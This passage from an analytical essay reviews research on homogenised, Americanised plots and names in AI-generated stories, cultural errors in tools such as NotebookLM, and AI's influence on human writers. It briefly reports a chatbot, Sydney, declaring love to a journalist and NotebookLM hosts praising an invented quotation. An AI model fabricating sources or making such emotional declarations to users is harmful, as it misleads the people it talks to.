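On average, both models' texts were closer to the tradition they were meant to follow (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56). Naming a tradition therefore makes some difference, which is evidence against the strongest claim, that all the stories come out the same. The models' texts for different traditions also resembled one another (0.52 to 0.66), which the study calls partial homogenisation. That conclusion is hard to assess because the study gives no score for how similar the original traditions are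 to each other. The scores also reflect shared topics and names more than plot, so a text can score well by mentioning Pabuji and his cattle even if its plot differs from the original.

### Does a local language help?

TALES found that models made more errors when prompted in local languages than in English. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more misrepresentations than English ones, and stories in nine languages with less training text available, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many. Most of the increase came from language mistakes. Cultural inaccuracies fell to 0.4 per story in the second group, probably because those stories contained fewer cultural details to get wrong.

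*Which India Survives Translation?* also found lower scores for prompts in regional languages:

| Tradition | Similarity to the originals, English prompts | Similarity to the originals, regional-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthani (prompted in Hindi) | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Tamil | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.39 |

These drops may result more from the measurement than from the stories. The originals were in English translation, and the comparison program was trained mainly on English, so a faithful Bengali tale could score badly just for being in Bengali. The study acknowledges this problem and doesn't test whether the differences are statistically significant. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that prompting in several languages made answers more varied and roughly halved the rate of invented facts. Both results could be right, since more varied answers aren't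 necessarily more faithful to one tradition.

Rettberg's colleague Anne Sigrid Refsum read the stories in her study herself, which avoids the measurement problem. For *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers* (2025), she asked four chatbots in Norwegian for a folktale about a young woman who discovers that her suitor murders women, and collected 32 versions. The chatbots mostly made up other tales when she gave the title, but when she gave the tale's number in the international folktale index, the results resembled the Brothers Grimm's German version, "The Robber Bridegroom".

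Borrowing from the Grimms changes what the tale is about. In the Norwegian versions, the suitor's house is splendid, which makes the warning the woman receives there more disturbing. The chatbots nearly always made the house dark and dilapidated, as the Grimms did. They also favoured the Grimms' cannibalism over the implied sexual violence of the Norwegian tale. Refsum found "Norwegianness" mostly in the props, and DeepSeek's own list of Norwegian features included cured meat, a barn and a sawhorse. The index number may have led the chatbots to the best-known version. Even so, they defaulted here to a gruesome German tale rather than the American small-town plot, so a model's default depends on the request.

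It is often debatable whether a detail in an invented story is wrong. In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026) describes clearer errors by NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns uploaded documents into a conversation between two artificial hosts with American accents. She uploaded the Norwegian papers for a board meeting at her faculty. The hosts placed the university "here in the US" and described tuition fees as its largest source of income. In fact, Norway's public universities get most of their money from the government and charge European students no tuition. The hosts also missed the point of a rude joke that depends on the Norwegian word *mus*, which can mean "mouse" or "vagina", and explained it as a fairy tale about wishes.

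Rettberg generated 20 podcasts from an empty PDF to see what the tool adds by itself. Most sounded convincing, and in one the hosts praised a mysterious quotation that the model had made up. She chose the other documents to provoke mistranslation, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. But the board papers were in Norwegian and about a Norwegian university, and the hosts still placed the university in the United States.

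## What may cause the pattern, and what it says about a model's values

American training text may explain why NotebookLM moved a Norwegian university to the United States. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that it also explains the plot most of their stories share. They also discuss the way models predict text, OpenAI's filtering and later training, and their own prompt as possible causes. They could test little of this because they used a single prompt and had no access to the training text.

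### American text and average stories

Rettberg and Wigers think gpt-4o-mini probably learned from much of the same material as GPT-3, the 2020 model that was the last for which OpenAI published a training mix. A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60% of that mix. Another 22% came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Those pages made up less than 4% of the collected text, so OpenAI weighted them at almost six times their share. Two collections of books that OpenAI did not describe supplied a further 16%. Rettberg and Wigers first suggest that these might include self-published novels, and later write that "we know" self-published romances are in the training data. They add that these romances often have the same return-to-a-small-town plot as Hallmark films.

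A mostly American collection would explain why Norwegian villages recover in the same way as American towns. It wouldn't explain why the model produces this plot rather than another American one, such as the western or the gangster story, or why the stories lack the romance of the Hallmark films.

Rettberg and Wigers also call language models "normalising", because the models amplify common patterns and drop unusual ones. They suggest that stability is natural for a program that learns which things occur together but not what causes what. This seems too general, because the same model wrote some Indian stories about a protagonist who leaves the village for an education, and StoryScope found that the protagonist's choices brought about the ending more often in AI stories than in human ones.

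### Filtering and post-training

The missing romance and violence may have more to do with what OpenAI removed. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), that it filters hate speech and adult content out of the pre-training text. It then trains the model with human feedback, where people judge the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Rettberg and Wigers point out that many subjects that companies train models to avoid are central to novels and films.

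How much this explains depends on how broad the filters are. A filter for pornography wouldn't remove Hallmark films. But Rettberg and Wigers note that one definition of toxic language in research on training data includes flirtation, threats and insults. A filter that broad could remove much ordinary romance, and it would also be consistent with the softened conflicts in the Palestinian and Israeli stories. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how broadly it filters.

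The July 2025 version of the paper gets part of this training wrong. It places gpt-4o-mini in OpenAI's o-series, a family of models that learn to reason step by step before they answer, and cites a safety document for two other models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o4-mini* page does place that model in the o-series. But the "o" in gpt-4o-mini stands for "omni", and OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page describes a "small model for focused tasks" without mentioning the series. The reasoning training and refusal scores that Rettberg and Wigers cite therefore apply to other models. Their wider argument still holds, because OpenAI's announcement confirms the filtering and the human feedback.

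### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Researchers can examine these explanations more directly with OLMo 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used OLMo 3 to trace repeated words in AI stories back to training data.

Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Each answered each prompt 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words in total. Another model then picked out the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least two of the four models used, and looked for where the frequencies drop sharply.

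Eleven words were above that point: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor; and "lighthouse". At least one of them occurs in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" alone occurs in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", an even higher share than gpt-4o-mini titled "The Whispering Pines".

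The names differ from model to model, though Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models. Gemini used "Elias" about twelve times as often as GPT or OLMo did, and Claude hardly used it. Almost every "Mara" came from GPT, and almost every "Elara" from OLMo.

People seldom write these words. Hamilton and Mimno compared the generated stories with 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with the fiction in OLMo 3's training data. The table gives uses per million words for four of the eleven:

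| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Amateur writers don't account for the lighthouses either. Of 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, only 235 mention one.

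The words are more common in the post-training fiction, but still far rarer than in the models' output. OLMo 3's post-training data contains 78,958 stories, and Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of the eleven words in only 3,053 of them, or just under 4%. (Their breakdown by training stage adds up to 3,010.) This count exaggerates the number of lighthouse tales, since a single mention of a baker is enough for a story to be included. Many of the other stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, some with crude humour or adult content.

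If models simply reproduced the most common material in their training data, OLMo would write fan fiction when asked for a story. Likewise, showing that American text is full of women returning to small towns, as in the Bergen plot, would not by itself explain why gpt-4o-mini writes about them so often.

But the result doesn't rule out a subtler version of the same idea, because a setting can be rare and still be the most likely choice. Suppose 1% of training stories were set at a lighthouse and every other setting appeared in less than 0.5%. A model that always chose the most likely setting would set every story at a lighthouse.

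The comparison also mixes different kinds of request. About three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied. Users in those conversations typically gave long instructions, and someone who asks for a new episode of a cartoon, for example, will not get a story about Elias. Hamilton and Mimno don't report how often the eleven words appear in answers to requests that left everything open, which would be a more relevant figure.

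Hamilton and Mimno find that the words become more common as post-training proceeds. The share of stories with at least one of them is 3.0% in the example answers that OLMo learns from first, 8.0% in the later data on preferred answers and 10.9% in the final stage, which uses rewards. This fits Thennal D K and Hatzel's finding that OLMo's stories grew more alike after the stage of example answers. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training pushes models towards the "safest" stories, without copyrighted characters or sex, but they leave testing this to others. They counted only the preferred answer where the data pairs it with a rejected one, so their figures can't show whether lighthouse stories tended to be preferred.

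### From repeated words to a repeated plot

Stories can share a vocabulary without sharing a plot. In the Gemini story that Hamilton and Mimno print, Elias has spent forty years tending a captured nebula in a lighthouse that signals to the stars. Nobody in the printed passage comes home from the city or organises a festival. Some details in the 20,000 stories do resemble the Bergen stories. About a fifth of them contain the word "village", the professions suggest an idyllic past, and other frequent words, such as "restorer" and "caretaker", describe people who look after old things. Someone would have to read the stories to find out whether these people also save their communities.

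Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether the Bergen prompt caused the similarity. Hamilton and Mimno's prompts named no nationality and still produced very similar stories, so asking for national character can't be the only cause of sameness. It may still influence which story the model repeats. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the change from trains and pines to lighthouses comes from the prompt.

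Researchers could try to trace the plot itself by running the Bergen prompt on OLMo 3 and searching its training data for the same sequence of events. That would be harder than searching for "Elias", because they would first need a reliable way to recognise the plot in millions of documents.

### Does the model value stability?

The title *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* could be read as a statement about what the model values. At least three different claims are possible:

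- The model writes stories about restored stability when the prompt specifies little.
- It would write them under many different prompts.
- It prefers stability in general, including when it gives advice or acts for a user.

The Bergen study supports the claim about defaults, but only for one model and one prompt wording. The evidence so far suggests that the plot often doesn't appear with other prompts, though this is uncertain. For example, when Refsum asked chatbots for a gruesome German tale by its index number, they produced one.

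Showing that a model prefers stability in general would require evidence beyond its stories. Crime novelists don't usually approve of murder, and a model that writes a cosy story may only be producing what its training rewarded in stories. The same model might still advise a user to leave home for a better job.

Surveys suggest that OpenAI's models did not express especially traditional values. As Rettberg and Wigers report, Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that the models defaulted to "self-expression values", survey researchers' term for priorities such as tolerance and personal freedom. A heroine who gives up her career to revive her town's customs does not fit those values well. Specifying a cultural identity in the prompt also moved the models' answers closer to that culture, whereas changing the nationality in the Bergen prompt mostly changed the scenery. The models Tao and colleagues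 tested are now several generations old, but the contrast shows that results can depend heavily on whether researchers ask for an opinion or a story.

Later studies have found similar gaps between other kinds of output. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), six models often stated a value and then chose actions that did not match it, and the size of the gap varied by culture and topic. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values researchers infer from a model's short answers and those they infer from its long ones. This is a particular problem for predicting a brief piece of advice from a 1,500-word story. Fiction complicates the prediction further because characters have values of their own. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models could reliably match values to actions but became less consistent when they had to act out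 those values as a persona.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) is the study closest to the Bergen plot. It made models choose between values in everyday dilemmas like those people post on social media. The models favored exploration and growth more when the dilemma concerned a career, and security and stability more when the advice was for women. The typical Bergen protagonist is a woman with a career, so these two tendencies would conflict in her case.

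Other evidence suggests that models' values are more consistent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares about 150,000 model responses with survey data from 95,000 people and concludes that advanced models converge on a "highly concentrated, idealized value core". If so, newer models may be more predictable than the gaps suggest.

These studies compare questionnaires, choices, arguments and dialogue, but not fiction. To fill this gap, researchers could ask a model for stories about a woman who is offered a job abroad, then ask it to advise a female user with the same offer. They could then compare how often the character stays home with how often the model advises the user to stay.

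### The comparison with fascist myth

Rettberg and Wigers also consider whether so much nostalgia has a political meaning. A protagonist who restores a community's lost glory might recall the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism, which centres on a myth of national rebirth after a period of decline. They reject the likeness for two reasons. The myth Griffin describes is revolutionary, but very little changes in the generated stories. His definition also requires ultra-nationalism, which rejects liberal institutions and Enlightenment humanism, while the characters don't want to conquer or destroy anyone.

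They add that the stories never mention the nation, but they read only part of the collection, so they can't know this. The Palestinian characters who fight for their land come close to having a national cause. But those characters fight with marches, murals and olive trees, so the comparison with fascism still fails.

### Sydney's declaration of love

Rettberg's own hypothesis extends beyond fiction to how chatbots behave. She came to it after a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney told a New York Times journalist, during a two-hour conversation in early 2023, that it was in love with him. In her proposal, Rettberg argues that the model had learned from human stories, where a declaration of love is a typical line for an AI. She rejects the idea, raised by some readers, that the program was conscious or mad.

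On this view, a model can follow a plot even when nobody has asked for a story, because the conversation resembles the start of one it has learned. Narrative bias would then matter for more than the quality of AI-generated fiction. This is a plausible explanation of Sydney's behavior, but we can't tell from one conversation how much of it came from old science fiction and how much from the journalist's questions or the chatbot's instructions.

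The Bergen stories don't provide the missing evidence, since they show only what a model writes when asked for a story. They also contain almost no romance, and their characters settle conflicts that Sydney would have made worse. If inherited plots do shape a model's behaviour, it must draw on very different plots in different situations. Rettberg's plan to train new models on a single kind of story would be a better test, if the researchers also study how those models behave in ordinary conversation.

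### Influence on human writers

The pattern matters more, whatever its cause, if it spreads to what people write. In her 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Rettberg warned that AI would push human expression towards American patterns. The most direct evidence Rettberg and Wigers cite is a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which Indian participants wrote in a more Western way with AI suggestions than without them.

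Rettberg and Wigers experienced this on a smaller scale when their journal returned their manuscript after a "light text edit" by an AI tool. The tool had Americanised the spelling, altered direct quotations, replaced "demonym" with "denomination", and changed the name of the researcher Rafael Pérez y Pérez to "Rafael Pérez and Pérez". It did not change the paper's structure.

Two experiments with fiction suggest that AI help can affect content as well as style. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a model. Their stories were more alike than those of writers who got none, but only by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, when the AI did more of the creative work, people relied less on personal experience and more on the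 popular genres of fantasy, crime and science fiction, but they did not move towards stories about village festivals.

A similar question arose about a professional novelist in November 2026, when the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten ran books by the crime writer Jørn Lier Horst through Skrivera, an AI detector for Norwegian. It flagged six of them. Horst acknowledges that he uses ChatGPT for research and to improve his text, but says that he is the writer and stands by every word. Gram (2026) writes in *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* that the research covers subjects such as landscape, building methods and police work, and that Horst compares the language help to that of an editor.

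Rettberg (2026), in *From action to static descriptions*, examined one of the books, the 2025 bestseller *Den siste saken* ("The Last Case"). Skrivera had classified 73% of it as AI-generated. When Rettberg uploaded the same text to another detector, Pangram, the figure was 34%. Horst says Skrivera also scored the article he wrote in his own defence at 72%, according to Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing tools. The two detectors' results for the novel are so far apart that neither is a reliable measure of how much of it a model wrote.

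Rettberg therefore compared the text with two earlier novels in the series, which Horst wrote well before ChatGPT existed. She found that the new book had more nouns and adjectives, fewer verbs and pronouns, and several phrases typical of AI. The earlier novels tend to show a place through what the characters do there, while the new one more often pauses the action to describe it. She was also amused to find "last" in the title, as in so many of the American stories, though the word is not unusual for a detective novel.

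The change towards static description is consistent with a model having rewritten some of the sentences. But comparing one book with two older ones can't rule out other causes, such as a different editor or a change in Horst's style as he aged. The comparison also concerns his prose, which could become more static without his plots becoming more nostalgic.
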